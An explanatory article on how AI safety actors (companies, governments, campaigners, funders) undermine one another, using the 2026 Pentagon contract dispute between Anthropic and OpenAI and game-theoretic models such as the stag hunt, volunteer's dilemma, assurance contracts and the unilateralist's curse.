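# How AI safety efforts undermine one another: the game theory and the evidence

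## What it means for safety efforts to defeat one another

People and organisations that want artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe can undo one another's work. They may back laws that cannot both pass, or each put off a costly precaution until somebody else adopts it. Research on these failures draws mainly on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It covers AI companies as well as the governments, campaigners and researchers trying to make AI less dangerous.

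A dispute over military AI in early 2026 had most of the elements of safety efforts defeating one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a demand from the Department of War (the Pentagon) for "any lawful use" of Claude. He insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Department had threatened to drop Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

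That evening Sam Altman, head of the rival developer OpenAI, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The next day the Pentagon said it planned to apply the label to Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work (The Decoder, 2026). *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Anthropic's two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said it had wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies, had asked the government to offer every company the same terms, and did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. On 4 March the Department confirmed the label anyway, and Amodei announced a court challenge in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

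Anthropic's refusal gave it leverage only while the Pentagon lacked a good substitute for Claude. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Axios reported that its Grok model was not considered a full replacement. OpenAI could supply one. OpenAI wanted peace between the government and the AI companies, and Anthropic's refusal prolonged the fight. Each company therefore undermined the other's aim, though both professed the same limits. It is unclear whether a joint refusal would have gone better. Defense officials objected to any private company dictating how the government uses AI, and two companies refusing together might only have hardened their position.

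Some of the companies' own staff saw the problem before the deal. By the evening of 26 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter arguing that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that its rival would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they meant the letter to "create shared understanding".

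### Safety actors, and what it takes to share an aim

A safety actor is a person, company, campaign group or public body that acts, at least in part, to reduce harm from AI. This includes developers, governments that write and enforce rules, evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, campaigners, funders, and researchers who work on making AI controllable. The words "at least in part" matter most for developers, since people at the same company can support opposing goals. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the money and beliefs in US AI politics, Gage (2026) traces $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman to a political network that wants one federal law to override the states' AI rules. Other OpenAI staff gave to a group allied with a different network, which campaigns for binding safety rules.

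Game theorists call anyone whose choice affects the result a player. A payoff is how much a player values a given result, including everything the player cares about, so a safety actor's payoffs may include lives saved as well as revenue. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and vice versa, so both are equilibria, and they work equally well. But a group can also get stuck in an equilibrium that every member dislikes, because several members would have to change their choices at once to leave it.

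Players have a common interest in the strict sense when they all value every possible result identically. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a study of how groups of AI systems can fail, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two people who want a prize that only one can have hold symmetric preferences, while two teammates who win or lose together hold identical ones. If two AI companies each want a careful company to lead the field, and each has itself in mind, they lack a common interest in this sense even if their mission statements match word for word. Hammond and colleagues concede that even teammates' preferences usually differ slightly, since each may care who scores the winning point. Shared aims among safety actors are therefore a matter of degree, and finding out how far real actors share them requires asking and observing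 them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and disagreement

Miscoordination occurs when players who share an objective get a worse result than they could have. Hammond and colleagues measure it by how far the players fall short of the best joint result, which is well defined because everyone ranks the results alike. They use "conflict" for cases where the players' aims partly differ and at least one player could have done better at nobody else's expense. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Actors disagree about facts when they want the same result but hold different beliefs about which action will bring it about. Hammond and colleagues do not list such disagreement as a failure mode, but they treat unequal information as a cause that can lead to miscoordination or conflict.

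An experiment in the same work shows a nearly pure case of miscoordination. The researchers took two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 and trained one on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose what to do. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each copy had learned a sound rule, but learning different rules made them worse at working together. These were small simulations with a model that is now very old, and the researchers built in the clash on purpose, so the failure rate doesn't generalise. The mechanism might apply elsewhere, though. For example, two regulators who each perfect their own testing standard could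 leave developers with two standards that no single procedure satisfies.

The three conditions call for different remedies. Hammond and colleagues point out that when players have identical preferences and can talk, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it, because no one has a reason to lie about the plan or deviate from it. This suggests a rough test, which is to tell each actor what the others intend to do. If they adjust and the problem goes away, it was miscoordination. If they carry on because each is convinced that the other's plan will fail, they need evidence about the plans. If they would carry on even after agreeing on the evidence, because they gain from different results, talk alone will not help much, and somebody has to change the incentives through a contract, a law or a side payment.

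The diagnostic gives a mixed result for the Pentagon case. The staff letter treats the case as a coordination failure that information could fix. But Altman had read Anthropic's position and endorsed its red lines before signing, which suggests that ignorance of that position was not the only cause.

The documents point more to a disagreement about facts. Amodei argued that a promise of lawful use protects nobody from mass surveillance, since current law already lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. OpenAI answered that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excluded it. On weapons, OpenAI said it would supply its models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. The news site Transformer called the surveillance claim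 "misleading at best" in *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Department added a clause against tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data, addressing the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. Fortune (2026) reported Altman's admission that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". At least part of the dispute was therefore about what the contract's wording would permit, and criticism led to a change in that wording.

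There was also rivalry. The two chief executives are former colleagues who now compete, OpenAI stood to take over Anthropic's business, and Amodei called the deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to The Decoder. The public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

### Choosing as if nobody else will respond

Authors use the phrase "coordination failure" for several of these things at once, which causes considerable confusion. An early and influential use is in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), which lists five ways that machine-learning systems sharing an environment can go wrong. Two of the five can happen without ill will from anyone.

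In accidental steering, several agents each push a system by an amount that would be harmless alone, but the combined effect is harmful. In Manheim's example, groups fishing in different regions each see only their local stock, and the whole population collapses when their combined catch passes a threshold that none of them could observe. In coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals, which need not be identical, are potentially compatible. In one of Manheim's models, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend what remains on using it. Bidding only changes how the resource is divided, while using it benefits everyone, so every dollar bid above a token amount is wasted. This waste can occur even if all the agents want exactly the same thing. Manheim compares it to scientists who put so much effort into winning grants that research as a whole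 can end up worse off. Safety researchers who compete for the same few funders could plausibly do the same, though the comparison alone does not show that they do.

Manheim's list also includes adversarial optimisation (exploiting gaps in a victim's model of the world), input spoofing and filtering (feeding the victim false or selected data) and goal co-option (taking over the system on which the victim runs). These three require an opponent, so they belong with conflict. Manheim attributes all five failures to agents acting on models that do not fully account for what other agents will do. Because every model simplifies, Manheim expects such failures wherever enough uncoordinated agents interact in a complex system.

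People do a version of this deliberately. *Doing good together*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, defines single-player thinking as choosing the best action while assuming that everyone else's actions stay fixed. That assumption is often fine, since a donor may be too small to influence anyone, or the other donors may give from personal attachment and take no notice. It fails among people who share a goal and watch one another.

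The guide's example is a research institute with a funding gap of $100,000. A single-player donor overestimates a gift that closes the gap by crediting it with the full value, when other donors would probably have closed the gap over time. It would also be wrong to conclude that the gift achieves nothing, because it frees those donors' money for something else and saves the institute's leaders time on fundraising. Single-player thinkers also miss trades. Two donors who each know a different charity well could swap what they know, and over time each could specialise. Single-player thinkers can also end up in situations where everyone's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

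80,000 Hours classifies those traps as coordination failures and uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, as its main example. Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, the dilemma is a conflict because the two prisoners value the outcomes differently. The distinction matters in practice because announcing a plan to cooperate fixes miscoordination but does little to stop a prisoner who gains by betrayal.

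OpenAI was thinking only partly as a single player. It tried to shape what others could do by asking for the same terms for everyone. But when it defended the deal publicly, it argued mostly from the merits of its own contract and said little about how signing would affect Anthropic's bargaining position that week.

### Four kinds of collision

Safety efforts run into one another in four main ways:

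- Rival plans: safety actors back measures that cannot both go ahead, and split the support that either would need.
- Lone action on a wrong estimate: where any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step alone, whoever overrates it most may take it on behalf of everybody, a tendency known as the unilateralist's curse.
- Waiting for others: each actor holds back from a costly step because another might take it, or because it would be useless unless the rest joined in.
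- Offset gains: one actor reduces a risk, and others respond by taking more of it, so that the total falls by less than expected or even rises.

Rival plans are the easiest to observe, since people argue for them in public. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but judged it net-negative as written because it would override state AI laws. Bullock wants Congress to fix the bill. Two people who fully accept that analysis could still disagree about whether to support an imperfect bill now or block it and hope for a better one. The campaign groups that Gage describes have a similar problem. One network, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, wants both US parties to champion AI safety. Another set of groups, which trackers of campaign money also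 label "pro-safety", wants the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry.

The Pentagon case could count as an offset gain or a rival plan, depending on whether one thinks OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's terms or equally protective.

### The kinds of evidence

A researcher can use a formal model to work out exactly what follows from a set of payoffs and to study one mechanism in isolation. But the researcher chooses the payoffs, and a small change in them can turn a coordination problem into a conflict. Nobody has measured what governments or AI companies want as precisely as the models require.

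In laboratory experiments, researchers observe real choices instead of assuming how people will behave. They can vary one feature at a time, such as whether the players may talk, and measure the effect. But the subjects usually play for small sums, finish within an hour or two, and know the rules and the payoffs, whereas safety actors argue for years about what the payoffs are.

Case histories from other dangerous fields, such as nuclear weapons or biological research, have the high stakes and the institutions that laboratory experiments lack. But historians tend to pick cases because something memorable happened, so they miss quiet successes and near misses. No one can rerun a case with a different choice, either.

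The record of AI companies, campaigns and laws is the most direct evidence, but also the noisiest, because it relies on leaked memos and statements written to persuade, and because outcomes usually have several causes. In the US elections of November 2026, every candidate targeted by the two main populist AI groups lost. But most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

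Surveys and interviews provide the best evidence of whether safety actors share an aim. However, they record what people say they want, which can differ from what their employers do, and people choose whether to respond. The staff letter over the Pentagon is also limited as a measure of opinion because employees chose whether to sign it. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had signed by 10 March. Google's parent company alone had employed nearly 200,000 people the year before, and the views of those who did not sign are unknown.

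## Games played by actors who want the same thing

Sensible players can get a poor result even when they want exactly the same thing. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives a minimal example with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button, and neither can influence what the other does. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. Both agents care only about this value.

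| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, Whiff would only turn 6 into 0 by pushing alone, and the same is true of Poof. Neither can do better by changing only their own choice, so "neither pushes" is an equilibrium, just as "both push" is. Regan was criticizing act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should choose the act with the best consequences. Whiff and Poof can both follow that rule and still end up with 4 units less than if both had pushed.

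Many people find it obvious that both should push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that players who know they are on the same side will choose as if they had planned together. Regan agrees that the answer is obvious in some sense, but denies that it follows from the rule. If Poof does not push, for whatever reason, the rule requires Whiff not to push either.

Whiff's best choice depends on *p*, the chance that Poof pushes. Pushing is worth 10*p* to Whiff on average, and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so pushing is better when *p* is above 3/8. Someone with no idea what Poof will do might assume even odds, which makes pushing worth 5 and not pushing worth 3. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, notes that many game theorists reject this shortcut, and some call it self-contradictory because it starts from the assumption that the other player chooses at random and ends with the conclusion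 that both will certainly push.

Some theorists prefer team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" and then does their part. If both players reason this way, both push. But as Hayward points out, doing one's part is only wise if enough of the others also reason as a team, so the players face a new coordination problem about how to reason. In Regan's own solution, each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains in its summary of the book that if Poof is set on not pushing, Whiff should hold back too. For safety actors, the hard part is likely to be finding out who is willing to cooperate.

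### Private stakes and the stag hunt

Real safety actors also care about their own credit, funding and reputation. Suppose two AI developers each choose between a strong precaution, such as delaying a release until outside testers have finished, and a modest one, such as publishing their own test results. If both take the strong precaution, each gets a payoff of 10. A developer that takes the modest precaution gets 6, whatever the other does. A developer that takes the strong precaution alone gets 0, because it loses customers and its rival still releases a model that outside testers haven't finished checking. Each cell below lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

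| | B strong | B modest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A strong** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A modest** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

This is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which players get the best outcome only if they all cooperate, but each can get a smaller, safer payoff alone. Coordination games have several stable outcomes, and each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. The name comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a deer hunt that fails if anyone leaves to chase a hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) analyses a version in which a hare is worth 3, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing.

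The strong precaution is now worth 10*p* on average and the modest one always yields 6, so each developer must be more than 60% confident that the other will take the strong precaution before it is worth taking. Skyrms' hunters need 75% confidence. Whiff needed only 37.5%, because holding back was also risky. Whiff would have got nothing by holding back if Poof had pushed, whereas a developer that takes the modest precaution gets 6 whatever the other does.

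Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if it is the safer option for a player who is unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, the safer option is the one with the higher average payoff if the other player is equally likely to choose either. For Whiff and Poof that option is pushing, so the best equilibrium is also risk-dominant. For the two developers it is the modest precaution, which yields 6, while the strong precaution yields an average of 5. Both developers could therefore want the strong outcome and know that it is stable, yet reasonably avoid it. Small changes in the payoffs can make the strong precaution the safer option. For example, if customers or regulators rewarded a developer that took the strong precaution alone enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 3, each developer would need to be only 43% confident, rather than 60%,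 that the other would take it too.

Larger groups need much more confidence in each member. Suppose five developers must all join. If each of a developer's four peers joins independently with chance *q*, the strong precaution is the better choice only when *q*⁴ is above 0.6, which means *q* must be above about 88%. A developer who is 80% sure of each peer should choose the modest precaution, because the chance that all four will join is only 41%. With ten developers, *q* must be above about 94%. Skyrms quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never could.

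The 88% figure depends on two assumptions that people designing a joint plan might be able to change. The first is that all five developers must join. If the strong precaution works with any four, each developer needs only about 67% confidence in each of the others. The second is that the developers decide independently. If the other four will either all join or all stay out, perhaps because they follow the same industry standard, 60% confidence that they will join is enough.

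Players can also choose badly when they judge an option by their share of the credit. In one of Regan's examples, 100 people can each produce 1 unit alone or join a project that is worth 110 units and needs at least 60 of them. Ninety-nine have already joined. An equal share of the credit would give Jones, the last person, 1.1 units, so Jones joins and adds nothing to the project. In a second version, the project is worth 50 units and exactly 59 others have joined. Jones's share would be only 0.83 units, so Jones works alone and the project's 50 units are lost. Funders who reward grantees by their share of a success could cause both mistakes, crowding people into projects that would succeed anyway and drawing them away from projects that need one more member.

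Models of how groups change over time are mostly discouraging. In the standard model of cultural evolution, where successful behaviour spreads, a group in which nearly everyone hunts hare goes back to hunting hare. If people occasionally make mistakes or experiment, the group can switch between hare and stag, but Skyrms reports that it spends almost all its time hunting hare. The outlook is better in a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, where hunters can choose their partners and stag hunters learn to seek each other out. If they find partners faster than people change strategy, imitation slowly converts the rest to hunting stag. This process might work for AI evaluators who share test methods, since a few can benefit from sharing while others stay out, but it is less help to developers considering a precaution that is useless until every rival adopts it.

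### When the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma

The modest developer above gets a payoff of 6 whatever its rival does. In a competitive market, it might gain when only its rival takes the precaution, because it could win the customers who do not want to wait. The table shows what happens as that gain grows and every other payoff stays the same.

| Payoff to a modest developer whose rival alone is strong | Game | Confidence needed to go strong |
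| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Stag hunt | 60% |
| 8 | Stag hunt | 75% |
| 12 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |

If a developer gets 12 by staying modest while its rival goes strong, it should stay modest even when it is certain that the rival will go strong. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers stay modest and get 6, although each would get 10 if both went strong.

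Talk alone cannot solve this. A developer that plans to stay modest wants its rival to go strong, so it would promise to go strong too, and the rival learns nothing about its plans from the promise. Even a believed promise would not help, because the rival would gain by exploiting it. When the payoff is 6, a developer that plans to stay modest has nothing to gain from lying. In the middle case, the developers would stay in the good equilibrium once they reached it, but assurances are hard to trust because each developer would like the other to go strong even if it plans to stay modest itself.

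Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place games on a scale from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict. They point out that the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes contain some common interest. Knowing that two safety actors share some interest therefore reveals little about which game they are playing.

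Repetition can help players in a prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms' example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. A player can either never cooperate or use what Skyrms calls the trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player doesn't and then never cooperate again. On average, two trigger players get 7.5 each in total, and two players who never cooperate get 5 each. When a trigger player meets one who never cooperates, the trigger player gets 4 and the other gets 7.

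Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, since cooperating with a trigger player yields 7.5 and refusing yields 7, but mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each player needs to be about 67% confident that the other is a trigger player before cooperating is worthwhile. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if the chance of another round is below 50%. Developers who think the next model may decide the race would expect little chance to punish a broken promise later.

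### Two bills, and one chance to pass a law

In the game Bach or Stravinsky (called the battle of the sexes in older textbooks), both players prefer agreement to none, but each prefers a different agreement. For example, one campaign group might prefer an AI bill that requires safety testing, while another prefers a bill that makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Neither bill can pass unless both groups back it. Each group values its preferred bill at 10, the other bill at 6, and no law at 0.

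The groups can know all of this and still fail to pass a law. Each does best to insist on its own bill if it thinks the other has more than a 3/8 chance of giving way. If both give way with a probability of exactly 3/8, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and 53% of the time no law passes, either because both insist (39%) or because each backs the other's bill (14%). Each group then averages 3.75, less than the 6 it would get if the other's bill passed. If they agreed to toss a coin and both back the winning bill, each would average 8.

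Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, applies the game to AI developers who want to keep their systems from fighting one another, and considers what happens when one side moves first. The other side then adapts, because it prefers its second choice to no agreement. A credible public commitment has the same effect, but if both groups commit at once to different options, neither can adapt and they fail to agree. In repeated play, a group may also give up this year's bill in the hope of getting its own next year. Once the parties reach an agreement, though, nobody has to enforce it, because any party that leaves makes itself worse off.

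Torges also expects agreement to be easier before the parties know whom each option will favour. The options then look more alike to them, but they can still see that agreeing on one is valuable. That is a reason to settle a testing standard before developers know which of them will pass it easily. The parties may also disagree about what is fair. If one option produces larger total gains and another splits the gains more evenly, each side can sincerely believe that the option it prefers is the reasonable compromise.

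### Waiting for a volunteer

In a volunteer's dilemma, one player's sacrifice is enough to benefit everyone, so each player hopes another will make it. Suppose several evaluators have each found that a popular AI model gives dangerous help with weapons. One public report would force a fix, which each evaluator values at *b*. Whoever publishes loses something worth *c*, perhaps early access to the developer's next model.

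In each of *n* equilibria, a different evaluator publishes and the others don't, but if the evaluators are all alike, nothing determines which one publishes. In the equilibrium where all *n* behave alike, each publishes with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing costs an evaluator *c* and brings it an extra benefit *b* only if nobody else publishes, so the chance that all the others stay silent must equal *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody publishes is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

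If the cost of publishing is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody publishes is 4% with two evaluators, 13% with five and about 17% with ten. Each evaluator is more inclined to wait when there are more of them, so the chance that any given one publishes falls from 80% with two to 16% with ten. They also duplicate work, since with ten evaluators, two or more publish about half the time when one would be enough.

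The same problem arises even when actors are not selfish and have exactly the same interests. In another of Regan's examples, Whiff and Poof share a total of 4 if exactly one pushes, 3 if both push, and 0 if neither does. This is a volunteer's dilemma in which the benefit is 5, each push costs 1, and both agents count every cost as their own. If they choose independently and with the same probability, the best they can do is push 80% of the time, which still leaves a 4% chance that neither pushes. Regan uses the example to argue against the idea that agents in identical positions should act identically, since the best plan here is for only one of them to push.

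Greater concern for the result helps because it raises the benefit, *b*. If the cost is a hundredth of the benefit, ten evaluators all stay silent about 0.6% of the time. But assigning the job to a named evaluator can eliminate that risk, and it also avoids duplicated work.

### Focal points and common knowledge

Players who cannot talk may still coordinate if one option stands out to all of them. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling made such options, now called focal points, central to the study of coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Both love cappuccino and know this about each other, so they meet at the coffee bar. Hayward notes that when two options are equally good, an outsider's advice can also help players coordinate by making one of them stand out.

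An existing standard or the first draft of a rule might be focal for safety actors even if nobody thinks it is the best option. But an option only helps them coordinate if it stands out to all of them. In Hammond and colleagues' experiment, the obvious side of the road to pull over to was different for each of the two driving models.

Players can do more when they have common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The encyclopedia contrasts this with mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may think that nobody else does. In one of its puzzles, some people at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own face. If two people are messy, each sees the other, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until every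 messy person has wiped their face.

Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped immediately, so both wipe at the second ring. Both already knew the announced fact, but neither could have worked out the answer without the announcement, because from it each learned something about what the other knew.

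Private assurances may leave people unsure whether others will act. If five developers speak in pairs, all five may be willing to take a strong precaution while each doubts that the others have heard enough to act. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example of such doubts. Its two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the stag-hunt payoffs of 10, 6 and 0.

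Suppose joint strong action by organisations A and B can work only if a regulator is receptive. There is a 50% chance that it is, and only A finds out. If the regulator is receptive, A's computer emails B's. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses 1% of messages, so the exchange eventually stops.

1. If B receives nothing, the likeliest reason is that A had no good news to send. B stays modest.
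2. If A sends the news and hears nothing back, either the news was lost or B's confirmation was. The first is slightly more likely, because B can only confirm news that has arrived. A is therefore less than 50% confident that B knows, when strong action needs more than 60%. A stays modest.
3. If B confirms and hears nothing more, it is slightly more likely that B's confirmation was lost, which leaves A in the position of step 2. B stays modest.

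The same step applies to every later message. After twenty successful messages, both organisations know that the regulator is receptive, and each knows a great deal about what the other knows, but both still make the modest choice. The argument works because strong action requires more than 50% confidence, which is to say that the modest choice is risk-dominant. With Whiff and Poof's payoffs, where 37.5% is enough, A could act on the good news and B on the first email.

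Most people would surely go ahead long before the twentieth email. The chain of reasoning works only if each player follows every step and is sure that the other does too. It breaks if B suspects that A will act after a few confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that players can also choose the riskier, more rewarding action without long chains of knowledge if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages rarely fail. The AI Alignment Forum essay *contra common knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than people suppose.

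*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all together. Many safety actors meet in a similar way, at overlapping conferences and in working groups. Perfect common knowledge is probably unnecessary, but one statement that everyone hears at once should help actors coordinate more than a round of private calls would, especially when anyone who acts alone stands to lose a lot. The Google and OpenAI employees who published their letter during the Pentagon dispute seem to have understood this.

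### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if named others make or keep the same promise. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who may make room for another car only if its driver commits to moving along and not staying in the lane. An assurance contract makes a group of such promises take effect under the same condition. For example, five developers might each sign an agreement to delay their next release for outside testing, which binds them only if all five have signed by 1 June.

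This removes the main risk in the stag hunt. A developer that signs gets 10 if the other four also sign. If any of them refuses, it can carry on with the modest precaution and get 6, which is also what it gets if it doesn't sign. Signing is never worse, so any chance that the others will sign is reason enough to do it, whereas without the contract each developer had to be 88% confident in each of the others. In practice signing has drawbacks, such as legal work or alarmed investors. If these reduce the payoff from signing by 0.4, each developer still needs only about 56% confidence in each of the others.

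The trigger matters because if five developers each informally promise "I will if the rest do", they can all keep their word without anyone acting. Hayward makes this point about people who will cooperate only conditionally, who as a group have nothing to prompt them to start. A deadline and a public list of signatures solve that problem.

The contract needs less enforcement in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, once all five have signed and expect one another to follow through, each gets more by delaying than by backing out. In a prisoner's dilemma, all five would still sign, since the agreement beats mutual refusal, but each would gain by breaking the promise when the trigger is met. The signatories would then need a way to check compliance and penalties larger than that gain.

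Requiring every signature also lets any party block the agreement, including one that never wanted it. If only four of five must sign, no single party can block it. But if outsiders also benefit from the agreement, a developer that expects the other four to sign could stay out and be safer without delaying its own release.

### Altruists with slightly different values

People who don't care about credit or money can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma if their values differ a little. Suppose two funders each have $1 million. One is most worried about losing control of advanced AI, and the other about AI-enabled fraud. Both also value independent testing of AI models, which would reduce both dangers. Each funder values a dollar spent on testing at 1, a dollar spent on its own favourite cause at 1.5, and a dollar spent on the other's at 0.

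Each funder gets more value by paying for its own favourite, whatever the other does, so both do, and each values the result at 1.5 million. If both had paid for testing, each would have valued the result at 2 million. Testing is a public good for these funders because part of the benefit of paying for it goes to somebody else, so it gets too little money. With ten such funders, each would value the result at 1.5 million instead of 10 million. The problem disappears if the funders have identical values or nothing in common, but safety actors are probably somewhere in between. They may do even worse if they pay for advocacy, since one funder's campaign to shift public attention from fraud to loss of control directly undoes the other's work.

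In a 2017 talk, *Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the idea that altruists should stop asking "what difference can I make?" and instead ask what their group can achieve. She was answering critics who charge that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, neglects political reform because it looks only at what one individual can do.

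Greaves gives the example of a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases do not change the order, but a shopper who does not know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the deaths of 25 chickens. The expected result is one death, the same as ordering one chicken from a farm. Joining a march is similar, because nobody knows how many people it needs to succeed or how many others will turn up. Someone who correctly calculates the expected effect of their own choice will therefore see the case for joining. Greaves adds that individuals can also organise other people.

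Hayward disagrees, using the story of Henry, an altruist whose advisers tell him to give to charity because they predict too few people will join him in politics. His equally altruistic friends hear the same advice and take it, which makes the prediction true. If each assumes the others are as likely to choose politics as charity, and success needs a large majority, each will rightly conclude that politics is hopeless.

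Both can be right, depending on the threshold. Regan's 100 people can again choose between a joint project worth 110 units and working alone for 1 unit each, and each person thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining. If the project needs 60 people, each person has about a 1.3% chance of being decisive. Joining is worth about 1.4 units, more than the 1 unit from working alone, so everyone who follows Greaves' calculation joins. If the project needs 70 people, joining is worth about 0.004 units, so everyone works alone and the group produces 100 units when it could have produced 140.

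Organising others matters most here. If somebody could raise everyone's estimate of the chance that others will join from 50% to 60%, joining the 70-person project would be worth about 1.3 units, and each person would have their own reason to join. Each of the two funders would still prefer its own cause even if it were sure that the other would pay for testing, so the useful option for them is to propose a binding deal.

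## When any one actor can act alone

Regan's joint projects fail when too few people take part. Other actions need only one person, so the danger is that someone will take a harmful one. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. The country had virtually no wild rabbits until 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

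*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the unilateralist's curse with Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia. Under the curse, whoever most overestimates the value of an action takes it, and so decides for everyone.

### How one wrong estimate decides for everyone

In the model, *N* actors can each take the same action. Its true value to the world is *V*\*, whoever takes it, but nobody knows *V*\*. Each actor's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. Each actor takes the action if their estimate is above zero. When the action is harmful (*V*\* is negative), the chance that somebody takes it can be derived in three steps.

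1. An actor holds back if their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero. The chance of this is *F*(−*V*\*).
2. Because the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* actors hold back is *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.
3. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

Suppose *V*\* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has an 84% chance of holding back.

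| Number of actors | Chance that somebody takes the harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

No actor in the model is selfish or biased, since each is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. The chance that someone takes a harmful action depends on how harmful it is compared with the size of the actors' errors. Five actors have an 84% chance of taking an action worth −0.5, but only an 11% chance of taking one worth −2. If the errors were twice as large, the chance for an action worth −2 would rise to 58%. The curse can therefore be as strong for a possible catastrophe as for a nuisance, if people's estimates of the catastrophe vary widely enough.

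The curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders all estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate wins and is usually too high. With four actors, the largest error averages about 1.03, just enough to make an action worth −1 look worthwhile. With ten actors, it averages about 1.54.

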